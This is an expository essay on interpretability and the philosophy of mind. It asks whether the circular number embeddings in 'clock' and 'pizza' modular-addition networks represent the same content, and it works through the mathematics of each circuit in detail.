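# Whether clock and pizza circuits give the same circular embedding different contents

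## The question and the ideas it needs

Modular addition is addition on a closed loop of numbers, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers often train small neural networks on it because the task is simple enough that they can work out how the trained network gets its answers. Many of these networks learn to store the numbers as points spaced evenly around a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that two networks can both have such a circle but use it differently. The later layers of one network add the angles of two points, while those of the other average the two points and find the direction in which the average lies.

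The question is whether the circle represents the same thing in both networks. If what a state represents depends only on the state itself, the two circles should have the same meaning, whatever the later layers do. If it depends on the later layers that use the state, the same circle could represent different things in the two networks. This is an old question in the philosophy of mind, and small networks are a good place to study it. Researchers can measure, replicate and alter an artificial network's internal operations in ways they cannot with a brain, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out about language models.

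### From a clock face to a circle of vectors

Adding two numbers modulo p means taking the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1 and 9 + 5 = 2. The experiments use larger values of p, usually primes. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which gave the first full account of a network of this kind, used p = 113.

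The network of Nanda and colleagues receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a one in the number's own place and zeros elsewhere. Nothing in this format makes 3 more like 4 than like 50. The network first replaces the list with an embedding vector, a row of 128 learned values that represents the number in later steps. The vectors then pass through layers, each of which calculates new values from the ones it receives, typically by forming weighted sums and applying a simple rule to the results, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Most of the networks in this literature are small transformers, in which an attention layer combines the vectors for the two numbers and a further block of layers processes the result. The network finally produces a logit for each of the 113 candidate answers. A logit is a score, strictly an unnormalised log-probability, and the network's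 answer is the candidate with the highest one.

All the weights in these sums start out random. Training repeatedly adjusts them, using pairs of numbers whose correct sums are known, so that the right answer scores higher. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which steadily pushes every weight towards zero. The network soon got the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised a table. It started to get the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By then its embedding placed each number a at a point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p.

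The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of steps round the circle from a to a + 1. With p = 12 and k = 1, the circle is an ordinary clock face. With k = 5, the numbers are still evenly spaced, but they run 12, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, and adding one means moving five places on. A network usually has several circles at once, each in its own plane within the 128 dimensions, so "the circle" means any one of them. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

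Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, studied a simple network for p = 97 and proposed an explanation for why training produces a circle. In their account, the output weights, which turn the last layer's values into logits, settle first, at equal angles from one another in a plane. The corrections that reach the embeddings then lie in that plane too, while weight decay shrinks any part of the embeddings outside it, so the embeddings form a matching circle. The circle's frequency seems to be largely a matter of luck. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved for two-layer networks that each unit starts with many frequencies, and that the one with the best combination of initial size and alignment outgrows the rest. If Tan and colleagues' account is right, it has an implication they do not discuss, which is that the layers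 that will read the circle influence how it forms, so the embedding and its use in a trained network do not develop independently.

Tan and colleagues call the circle a "robust empirical regularity". That describes the literature fairly but is a little strong for all networks. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for a circular embedding, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a network with a single neuron need not settle on a single frequency. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that in language models trained on addition from scratch, the appearance of such structure depends on how the model's input splits numbers into pieces. The puzzle requires only two networks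 that have the circle, so these results don't directly affect it. They do show that the circle is one solution among several, so researchers have to check for it in each network.

### Two ways of reading the circle

We use "reader" for the layers that take the circular embedding as input, because the word implies nothing about meaning. The two published proposals about what a reader does are the clock and the pizza.

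The clock circuit treats each number as a rotation to a point on a circle. To add two numbers, it multiplies the coordinates of their points in a way that adds their angles. The result is the point on the circle that represents the sum.

The pizza circuit computes the midpoint of the two embedded numbers and finds its direction from the circle's centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so that line identifies the sum.

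Researchers dispute whether trained networks really contain both clock and pizza circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the supposed clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the two as versions of one more abstract procedure in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Even if the sceptics are right, the clock is still a well-defined way to use a circle, and anyone can write one down and ask what its circle would represent. But the question would then compare an actual mechanism with a possible one, and would no longer be a puzzle about what training produces.

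### Vehicle, content and consumer

A walker and a surveyor carry copies of the same map. The printed sheet is the vehicle, the thing that does the representing. The content is what the sheet represents, for example that the footpath crosses the stream below the mill and that the hut is two kilometres further on. The walker uses the sheet to follow the landmarks in order, past the mill, left at the fork and up to the hut, while the surveyor measures distances on it with a ruler.

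Now suppose the printer stretched the sheet, so that the landmarks are in the right order but the distances are wrong. The walker reaches the hut without trouble, but the surveyor's figures are useless. Someone who thinks a map's content belongs to the map will say that both copies are wrong about distance, and that the walker never relied on the part that was wrong. Someone who thinks content depends on use may say that the walker's copy is accurate, because it did not represent distance for the walker. Both answers fit everything the two people do, so deciding between them requires some view about what makes a sheet of paper represent a distance.

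In a neural network, the vehicle is an activation vector, the list of values at some stage of the calculation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" for both the vehicle and the content, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. "The circle" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the arrangement of the vectors, which we can plot, or the cyclic order of the numbers, which the arrangement may or may not represent. From here on, it always means the arrangement.

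The walker and the surveyor are, loosely speaking, the map's consumers. The word has a narrower sense in teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories that explain content by functions, where a thing's function is roughly what selection or learning has kept it around to do. In this sense, a consumer is a system whose function is to act on a representation, and which thereby helps to fix what the representation means. Calling a network's reader a consumer is therefore a step towards one kind of answer. Every network with a circular embedding has a reader, but we need an argument to establish whether that reader is a consumer and whether clock and pizza readers are different consumers.

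The vector for 3 might represent the number 3, but it has other candidate contents. Since the clock composes rotations, its vector for 3 might represent a turn through three steps. The pizza never composes anything, and its vector for 3 might represent only a position, one end of a line whose midpoint matters to the computation. The kind of content is also in question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs its recipient, from imperative content, which directs the recipient to do something. "The first number is 3" is indicative and "turn three steps" is imperative. If the circle carried indicative content in the pizza network and imperative content in the clock network, its content would clearly differ between them. It is hard to say, though, what would make a row of numbers have one kind of content rather than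 the other.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

A vehicle that represents something is correct only if things are as it represents them, so it must be possible for it to misrepresent. Suppose a fault in the embedding table sends the input 3 to the point that belongs to 5. This would naturally be described as the network misrepresenting 3 as 5. But on a theory that a vector represents whatever produces it, the vector at that point represents "5, or 3 when the table is faulty", so it can never be wrong.

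A theory of content must therefore supply a standard that the system can fail to meet. Beckmann and Queloz describe two ways philosophers have tried to do this. Some hold that outsiders need only be able to judge the state correct or incorrect. Others hold that if a state has the function of representing one thing, its activation for something else counts as an error. Drawing on the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, Beckmann and Queloz add that training is a form of selection, so a network's internal states can acquire functions through it much as organs do through evolution.

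Modular addition is a harder case for either approach than it looks, because arithmetic directly settles only which final answers are right, and the embedding is several steps earlier. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre of the circle. The centre has no direction, so a pizza with only this circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. It will get at least one of the two sums wrong, even if all four numbers are exactly where they belong on the circle. In that case the calculation fails although the embedding misrepresents nothing, whereas in the case of the faulty table the reader works perfectly and the embedding is at fault. A theory that could not separate these two failures would count every weakness of the reader as an error in the circle, and it would conclude too easily that clock and pizza differ in content.

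### Three possible answers

Anyone who claims that the circles have different contents needs a theory on which use helps to fix content. They also need to show that the two circuits use the circles in relevantly different ways, because some differences in use don't seem to change content. For example, a program that doubles a number and a program that squares it do different things with their input, but few people would conclude that the numeral 6 means something different in each.

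The opposing answer, probably the one most people would give first, is that the embedding has one content, which the two circuits process differently. Two pupils can add 27 and 15 by different methods without disagreeing about what "27" means, and the clock and pizza circuits may be like the pupils. This answer still needs an account of what fixes the shared content if the circuit that reads the embedding does not. Candidates include the circle's structure, which matches the cyclic order of the numbers, and the fact that each vector occurs when its number is the input.

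The question may also rest on the mistaken assumption that the two networks share a vehicle, meaning the thing that does the representing. A plot of a circle shows two dimensions of a vector that may have 128, and each network has several circles. Zhong and colleagues found that their pizza network had extra circles that contributed little to its final answers. Perhaps the vehicle is a single point in one network and a pattern across several circles in the other. If so, the networks would have the same circle only in the plots, and a difference in content would be unsurprising.

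We can't decide between these answers by applying an agreed theory, because, as Nicholas Shea says in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), there is still no widely accepted theory of how mental representations get their meaning. It makes sense instead to apply several theories to the same case and see where their results differ. Those results are worthless if the case is badly described, so the description has to come first.

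The first step is therefore to compare the circles, since a relevant difference between these vehicles may settle the question by itself. The second is to examine the circuits that read them, which means establishing what clock and pizza compute, how to tell which of them a given network runs, and whether training ever produces both. If it doesn't, the comparison has to use a clock written by hand. Only then is it worth working out what the theories of content imply, starting with those that appeal to the circle's structure, followed by those that appeal to its consumer or to what the network exploits. The theories will probably disagree, in which case the answer depends on whether this particular difference in use is enough to make a difference in content.

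## Checking that two networks have the same circle

For p = 59, an embedding table has 59 rows of 128 values, and nobody can see a circle by reading them. Researchers look for one with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in the 128-dimensional space along which the rows differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Each direction, or principal component, gives every number one coordinate. Plotting the first coordinate against the second shows the numbers in one plane, and the third against the fourth shows them in another. In both example networks that Zhong and colleagues describe, these planes contain circles.

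The pizza network's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, counted in steps from the point for 0 to the point for 1. Counting in the other direction gives 59 − 44 = 15 instead of 44, and the two circles differ only by a reflection. So there are 29 different frequencies for p = 59, not 58.

### Scoring a circle

Zhong and colleagues wanted to sort many networks automatically, so they defined a score called circularity. Write v(a) for the coordinate that a principal component gives to the number a. The share of the component that belongs to frequency k is

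R(k) = 2 [(Σ v(a) cos wa)² + (Σ v(a) sin wa)²] / (p Σ v(a)²), with w = 2πk/p,

where each sum runs over all p numbers. Circularity is the largest R(k) for each of the first four components, averaged over the four. If v(a) is a pure wave such as cos wa, the first sum in the brackets is p/2, the second is 0 and Σ v(a)² is p/2, so R(k) is exactly 1. Random coordinates would score about 0.14 for p = 59. Zhong and colleagues count a network as circular if it scores at least 99.5 per cent, and both of their example networks score about 99.8 per cent.

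The score measures each component separately, so a table whose first four components were waves of four different frequencies would score a perfect 1 without containing a circle in any plane. A careful comparison therefore also includes a check that the two components in a plane have the same frequency and about the same spread. The score can also fail networks that do contain circles. A network with one perfect circle and only noise in its third and fourth components would score about 0.57 and fail. A network with two perfect circles of equal size can fail too, because any mixture of their axes is then an equally good set of principal components.

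Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, avoid the mixing by starting from the frequency. Writing E(a) for the embedding of a, they compute two vectors from the table:

C = (2/p) Σ E(a) cos wa and S = (2/p) Σ E(a) sin wa.

The part of E(a) that belongs to the chosen frequency is then exactly C cos wa + S sin wa, which lies in the plane of C and S. This separates circles of equal size, but the formula traces an ellipse for practically any table, even a random one, so a neat ring in this plane is not evidence that the network learned a circle. The evidence is the share of the table's total variation that the frequency accounts for, which would be about 1/29 for each frequency in a random table with p = 59.

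### How regularly the circle appears

Zhong and colleagues found that 34.31 per cent of their one-layer transformers, which varied in width and in how much attention they used, were circular. The share was 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four, although all these networks added correctly.

Work from 2026 makes the circle look more regular than this, partly because it measures different things. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on p = 31 with a range of learning rules, which differ in how they work out each neuron's share of a correction and turn it into a change of weights. Every rule that led to delayed generalisation produced the same kind of solution, with each number represented as an angle at a few frequencies. In all their training runs with p = 23, He and colleagues likewise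 found single-frequency waves in the neurons' weights. But these findings mostly concern networks that take the one-hot lists directly, with no separate embedding table, so they describe the first layer's weights.

In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) found that after their networks had generalised, the first two principal components of the embeddings formed an approximate circle, as did each later pair. These circles usually became visible only after the networks reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums, so a researcher who examines a network too early may find no circle even though it already adds correctly.

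A flat plot can also make points look like a ring when they do not form one in the full space. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) tested for a ring in the full space. They joined every pair of embeddings within a certain distance of each other, gradually increased that distance, and recorded the range of distances over which a closed loop lasted before the joins filled it in. With p = 197, the longest-lasting loop in their transformers had a range of about 0.08 before generalisation and 0.20 to 0.25 afterwards. In networks without attention, the range reached 0.29 to 0.35. When they shuffled a fifth or more of the training labels, the transformers failed to generalise within the 60,000 training steps, and this rise did not appear. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar rise using this kind of test on a network's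 activations.

A loop is a weaker finding than a circle, because a loop need not be round or have the numbers evenly spaced on it. A network could easily pass this test and fail the 99.5 per cent threshold, so the loops are compatible with the low percentages Zhong and colleagues report.

The frequencies a network learns are much less predictable, because they depend on the random starting weights, as He and colleagues showed for two-layer networks. In the wide two-layer networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the neurons divide about evenly among all the possible frequencies, so any two such networks share every frequency. Transformers tend to keep only a few, and Fuentes and colleagues selected the five strongest separately in each of the six training runs they compared. If two networks with p = 59 each kept three of the 29 possible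 frequencies at random, they would have only about a 29 per cent chance of sharing one or more.

### What "the same circle" can mean

If one network has a circle with frequency 17 and another has a circle with frequency 3, both with p = 59 and radius 1, the two circles consist of the same points, the corners of a regular 59-sided polygon, but the labels on the corners are in a different order. At frequency 17 the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, since 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. At frequency 3 its neighbours are 20 and 39. The distance between 0 and 1 is 1.57 on the first circle and 0.32 on the second. The circles therefore differ in their labelled distances, which are the distances between particular pairs of numbers.

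No linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch, can remove this difference by turning one labelled circle into the other. If one could, the difference would hardly matter, because a reader typically begins by forming weighted sums and could include the map in its first weights. At frequency k, the points for 1 and 58 (which is −1 modulo 59) add up to 2 cos(2πk/59) times the point for 0. That multiple is −0.47 at frequency 17 and 1.90 at frequency 3. A linear map preserves such relations, so it cannot change one multiple into the other. In *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026) prove a related result for hand-designed embeddings that have one circle for each of several primes. They show that any linear map that respects the circles' symmetries has to treat each circle separately.

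A much stricter standard is that each number should have the same activation vector in both networks. Independently trained networks will practically never meet it, because the 128 axes of the embedding space have no fixed meaning. Rotating every embedding and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. To get identical vectors, a researcher would have to copy one network's embedding table into another, freeze it and train only the weights that read it.

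Requiring the same labelled distances, apart from overall size, seems the right standard for this puzzle. Requiring only the same points would equate circles that put different numbers next to each other, while requiring the same vectors would count a change of axes as a difference in what the network has learned. Individual values can vary a lot while the structure stays the same. When Sager and colleagues evened out the size of the corrections that reached each neuron, the number of first-layer neurons in effective use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the network still found the same periodic solution.

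### Relabellings that preserve distances or sums

For p = 59, exactly 118 relabellings (2p in general) preserve every distance on the circle. Of these, 59 rotate the circle by s steps by adding the same number s to every label, counting s = 0. The other 59 reflect the circle by replacing each label a with s − a.

Most relabellings do not preserve addition. If we add 5 to every label, the true statement 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 7 + 8 = 10, which is false. Multiplying every label by a fixed number u preserves addition, because ua + ub = u(a + b). Any u except 0 works, so p = 59 allows 58 of these multiplications, including u = 1, which changes nothing. This count relies on 59 being prime. On a 12-hour face, doubling sends both 3 and 9 to 6, and only 1, 5, 7 and 11 are usable multipliers.

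Multiplying by u usually changes the distances, because it turns a circle of frequency k into one of frequency uk. The only relabellings that preserve both distances and sums are multiplication by 1 and multiplication by 58, which swaps each number with its negative. The difference between the symmetries of distance and those of addition will matter when we ask how much content the circle's structure can determine by itself.

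Relabelling the inputs also affects how to read published plots. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted a group of neurons with frequency 17 from a pizza network and one with frequency 21 from a clock network, both released by Zhong and colleagues. They first relabelled the inputs so that every group had frequency 1, using 7 as the multiplier for frequency 17. Tan and colleagues also reorder the labels before they show their circle. This is a sensible way to display a shape, but two circles that match after relabelling may have had different labelled distances before it.

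Relabelling can also fix a mismatch in frequency. For example, a researcher can reorder the embedding table and outputs of the pizza network with frequency 17 so that each number a takes the place of 29a. This changes the frequency to 21, because 17 × 29 = 493, which is 21 more than a multiple of 59. The network still adds correctly, and the layers in between stay the same. So a researcher can always give a pizza and a clock one circle in common without retraining either.

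Matching all of their circles is harder because the multiplier acts on every frequency at once. Here it turns 17, 3 and 44 into 21, 28 and 37. The possible sets of three frequencies fall into 126 families, and multiplying a set always gives a set in the same family. If two networks each had three frequencies chosen at random, the chance that some multiplier would match all three is 1 in 126.

### One number, a pair of numbers, or their average

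So far we have compared the embeddings of single numbers. Much of the literature on clock and pizza circuits studies pairs of numbers instead, and pairs produce different shapes from the same embedding table.

| What the points stand for | Coordinates | Shape | Distinct points for p = 59 | Pieces, loops, enclosed spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | (cos wa, sin wa) | Circle | 59 | 1, 1, 0 |
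| A pair, side by side | (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb) | Torus | 3,481 | 1, 2, 1 |
| The average of a pair | ½ (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) | Disc | 1,770 | 1, 0, 0 |

The torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. It needs four dimensions here because each number in the pair has its own circle. The last column gives the Betti numbers of the continuous shape on which the points lie. Topologists use these numbers to tell shapes apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives the disc, apart from a factor of two.

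When p is odd, the projection from four dimensions to two discards only the order of the two numbers, which addition does not need. This is because the midpoint of two points on a circle determines the pair unless it is the exact centre, which cannot happen when p is odd. Midpoints close to the centre are still hard for a network to tell apart.

Confusing the embeddings of single numbers with a circuit's intermediate results for pairs can make two networks seem to differ when they don't, or hide a difference between them. A common diagram shows the clock's points on the rim of a circle and the pizza's points scattered across the inside. Each point stands for a pair of numbers, and the clock's points are on the rim because that circuit has already added the angles. The diagram therefore compares intermediate results, and the two networks' embedding circles may be identical.

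A researcher could make a similar mistake with the networks without attention that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied. One design adds the two embeddings and another places them side by side. If both begin with a circle, the first produces a disc and the second a torus. A researcher who looked only at the first layer after the embedding would conclude that the networks represent numbers differently, when the difference arises only after the embedding. Nor do matching discs show that the circles match, because discs have the same Betti numbers whatever the frequency, so they can come from circles with different labelled distances. The torus doesn't show how the network reads the embeddings, since placing any two circular embeddings side by side produces one.

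To decide whether the two networks give the circle different contents, we should compare the circles that represent a single number. Averaging is the first step in how the pizza network reads its circle, so the disc is already partly a product of use. If we counted the disc as the vehicle, the networks could differ in vehicle simply because they differ in use, and we would have settled by definition what the theories of content are supposed to decide. Which networks form discs or tori is a separate empirical question that bears on whether training produces two mechanisms at all.

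The circle for one number depends on the design choice to share one embedding table between both positions in the sum. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with a separate table for each position. Circularity had no clear definition for these networks, so they stopped using it to filter the runs. The two tables often formed aligned circles, but in one pizza network the circles were misaligned, with 6 and 3 almost coinciding. To compare networks of this kind, a researcher would have to match both circles in each network and the angle between them.

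## How clock and pizza compute a sum from the circle

Suppose two networks have the same circle and receive the same numbers, a and b. The layers after the embedding start from the same four values in both networks: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. From these they must produce a logit for every candidate answer c, with the highest logit on the true sum.

The example below is 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour face with k = 1. In degrees, w is 360k/p, or 30° here, so 12 lies at 0°, 3 at 90° and 10 at 300°. The right answer, 1, lies at 30°.

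### The clock adds angles by multiplying coordinates

Turning the point for b through the angle wa moves it to w(a + b), the angle for the sum. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started. In the example, 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same position as 30°.

A network stores coordinates and not angles, so it needs the angle-addition identities:

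cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network used these identities, and they called the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues later named it clock.

In the example, the point for 10 is (0.5, −0.866) and the point for 3 is (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The result, (0.866, 0.5), is the point at 30°.

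The network then compares this point with each candidate answer, using one more identity:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

The left side is the logit for c. It equals 1 when c is the sum and is lower for every other candidate, if k and p have no common factor. In the example, the answer 1 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1. Computing the logits in this last step needs no further multiplication of inputs, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed for each candidate and the network can store them as output weights.

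The first step is harder because no weighted sum of the four coordinates can produce the position of a + b on the circle. A weighted sum always has the form f(a) + g(b), so changing b from 1 to 2 shifts it by the same amount whatever a is, but the shift in the position of a + b depends on a. The clock needs the four products in the first two identities.

When p is large, the margin between the logits of the right answer and the best wrong answer is very small. For p = 59, the best wrong answer on a single circle has a logit of 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. Adding the logits from several circles widens the margin. Nanda and colleagues give an example with p = 113, in which a candidate 8 away from the right answer has a logit of 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14 and −0.990 on the circle with frequency 35. These nearly cancel when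 added, while the right answer's logits add up to 2.

### Where the multiplication can come from

The attention layer in a transformer can multiply. It calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each input, with the weights summing to one, and adds up vectors made from the inputs in proportion to these weights. With constant weights this would be an ordinary weighted sum, but the weights depend on the inputs, so the layer multiplies one quantity that varies with a and b by another.

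Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on the first number was close to

½ + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb),

where α and β are constants. This formula accounted for about 98 to 99 per cent of the variation in each of the network's four attention heads, which are copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel with different weights. To see what follows from it, set β to zero and assume that the head passes on the embeddings E(a) and E(b) unchanged. Its output is then

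½(E(a) + E(b)) + α(cos wa − cos wb)(E(a) − E(b)).

The second coordinate of the last term multiplies out to α(½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a + b)). It contains sin w(a + b), one of the two values the clock needs, but also terms in a alone and b alone that the rest of the network has to remove or outweigh. The first coordinate contains cos wa cos wb. The other product needed for cos w(a + b), sin wa sin wb, has to come from another head or a later layer.

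The other part of the output, ½(E(a) + E(b)), is the average of the two embeddings. It is the only part left if α is zero, and the pizza algorithm starts from it. An attention layer of this kind therefore provides the terms that both algorithms need.

Only two of the four heads multiplied in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The weights of the other two varied in almost exactly opposite ways, and these heads passed on nearly the same vectors, so their products cancelled and together they only strengthened the embeddings. The network relied on five frequencies, so the products for the other three presumably came from the layer after attention. This network is at best a partial example of a clock that uses attention to multiply, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the ideal clock does not arise in training at all.

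A different type of network provides better evidence that attention can do this job. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to add modulo 23. The model received pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for the numbers, and had to draw the letter for their sum. When each letter always had the same picture, the attention weights and the vectors they multiplied both contained waves that were functions of a single number, mainly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9.

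Kim and colleagues then measured the activations after attention and one more set of weighted sums, but before the next nonlinear layer. Products of waves in a and b now dominated. At frequency 1, the coefficient of cos wa cos wb was 138,910 and that of sin wa sin wb was −139,849, which are nearly equal and opposite, as the identity requires. Nanda and colleagues had found similar pairs, but after a nonlinear layer that could have created some of the products. In the diffusion model, the products were present before the nonlinear layer, so attention is the natural explanation.

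Attention is a convenient way to compute products, but a network can compute them without it. Since 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)², any layer that can approximate a square can also approximate a product. Multiplying coordinates defines the clock, whichever layer does it.

### The pizza averages and then doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza in networks whose attention weights were constant, so that the first step could only add the embeddings. Two standard identities show what the average contains:

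½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The average is therefore the unit vector at the angle w(a + b)/2, multiplied by cos(w(a − b)/2). The sum a + b determines which line the average lies on, and the difference a − b determines how far along that line it is.

For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.067), which is 0.259 from the centre in the direction 15°. The formula gives the same point. The angle w(a + b)/2 is 390°/2, or 195°, and cos(w(a − b)/2) is cos 105°, or −0.259. The negative sign reverses the direction from 195° to 15°.

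A network therefore can't take the direction of the average as half the angle of the sum, because the two may differ by half a turn. Doubling the direction removes this difference, since half a turn becomes a full turn. For example, doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.

For p = 12, the lines for the twelve sums pass through the centre at intervals of 15°. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices, like those of a pizza cut into 24, which gives the pizza circuit its name. To compute the sum, the network has to find which pair of slices the average is in.

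The pizza can double the angle without multiplying any coordinates. It uses an approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

If t is w(a + b)/2, the coordinates of the two embeddings' average have absolute values |cos(w(a − b)/2)| |cos t| and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| |sin t|. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| equals cos 2t at every multiple of 45° and is never more than 0.17 away from it. Subtracting the second absolute value from the first therefore gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b). Doing the same with axes turned by 45° gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin w(a + b). These are the coordinates that the clock obtains by multiplication, both shrunk by the same factor.

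From here on the pizza is like the clock. It compares the point with each candidate, and the logit for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

With exact doubling, the right answer to 10 + 3, which is 1, gets a logit of 0.259 and its neighbours get 0.224. The approximation gives the point (0.183, 0.095), whose direction is 27.4° instead of 30°. The logits are then 0.206 for 1, 0.183 for 12 and 0.174 for 2, so 1 still has the highest logit.

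| Step for 10 + 3 | Clock | Pizza with exact doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) | The same |
| First combination | (0.866, 0.5), at 30° with length 1 | (0.25, 0.067), at 15° with length 0.259 |
| Second step | None | Doubling to 30°, with length 0.259 |
| Logit for the right answer, 1 | 1 | 0.259 |
| Logit for 12 and for 2 | 0.866 | 0.224 |

A network could also skip the doubling. For each candidate sum c, it could take the absolute value of the average's component along the direction wc/2, and the largest value would identify the sum. Zhong and colleagues mention this option but report that it isn't common in trained networks.

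Zhong and colleagues also prove that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) does not depend on the details of the circuit. Any weighted sum of the four coordinates that stays the same when a and b are swapped equals this factor times some function of a + b. The factor therefore appears in any network that treats its two inputs alike and only adds them before its first nonlinear step. This is why they regard the factor, rather than any particular way of doubling the angle, as the defining feature of a pizza circuit.

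### How a ReLU layer doubles the angle

Most of these networks have a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer rather than an operation for taking absolute values. Each unit in the layer forms a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The outputs of two units with opposite weights add up to an absolute value, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The approximate doubling needs four absolute values, and therefore eight units.

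Each of the eight units has a direction on the circle (0°, 45°, 90° and so on). A unit's output is the average's component along its direction, or zero if the average points away from it. Its output weights raise the logits of candidates whose angles are near twice that direction. For example, the units at 45° and 225° both raise the logits of candidates near 90°, because twice 225° is 450°, the same angle as 90°.

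In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the same arrangement in trained networks with many more units. They studied transformers for p = 59 with constant attention and 512 ReLU units. Nearly every unit in their main network responded most strongly to one frequency and affected the logits at that same frequency. The angle of the unit's preferred direction in the output was almost exactly twice the angle in the input.

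They interpret such a layer as a method of numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles. Let t be the direction of the average and φ the direction of a unit. Leaving out the average's length, which affects all the units alike, the unit contributes ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) to the logit for c. If there were units in every direction, the total would be an integral over the full circle:

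∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

Since 2t is w(a + b), give or take a full turn, the right side is ⅔ cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's logit apart from a constant. A real layer has a limited number of units, and each supplies one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the unit's contribution, and its width depends on the size of the unit's weights.

The integral doubles the angle because ReLU distorts a wave. As the average turns through a full circle, the weighted sum in a unit rises and falls once, as a pure cosine. ReLU cuts off the lower half, and the hump that remains is a mixture of waves:

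ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − …

The third term rises and falls twice in each turn. The output weights also go through two cycles as φ goes once round the circle, so when the network adds up all the units, the other terms cancel, leaving only this one. Eight evenly spaced units give a rough version, which is exactly the |cos t| − |sin t| circuit described above. In the network of Yip and colleagues, the units for frequency 12 were about 3° apart on average.

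For the four main frequencies of that network, the sum over the actual units was close to the integral, differing by 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed limit on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on every pair of numbers. This limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, but any limit below 100 per cent shows that the interpretation captures something real about the weights.

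The account fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every unit not dominated by a constant had the same main frequency in its input and output. Of those 100, 78 closely followed the rule of doubled directions at all their main frequencies. The 100 networks contained 358 circuits, counting one for each main frequency in each network, and the errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of them.

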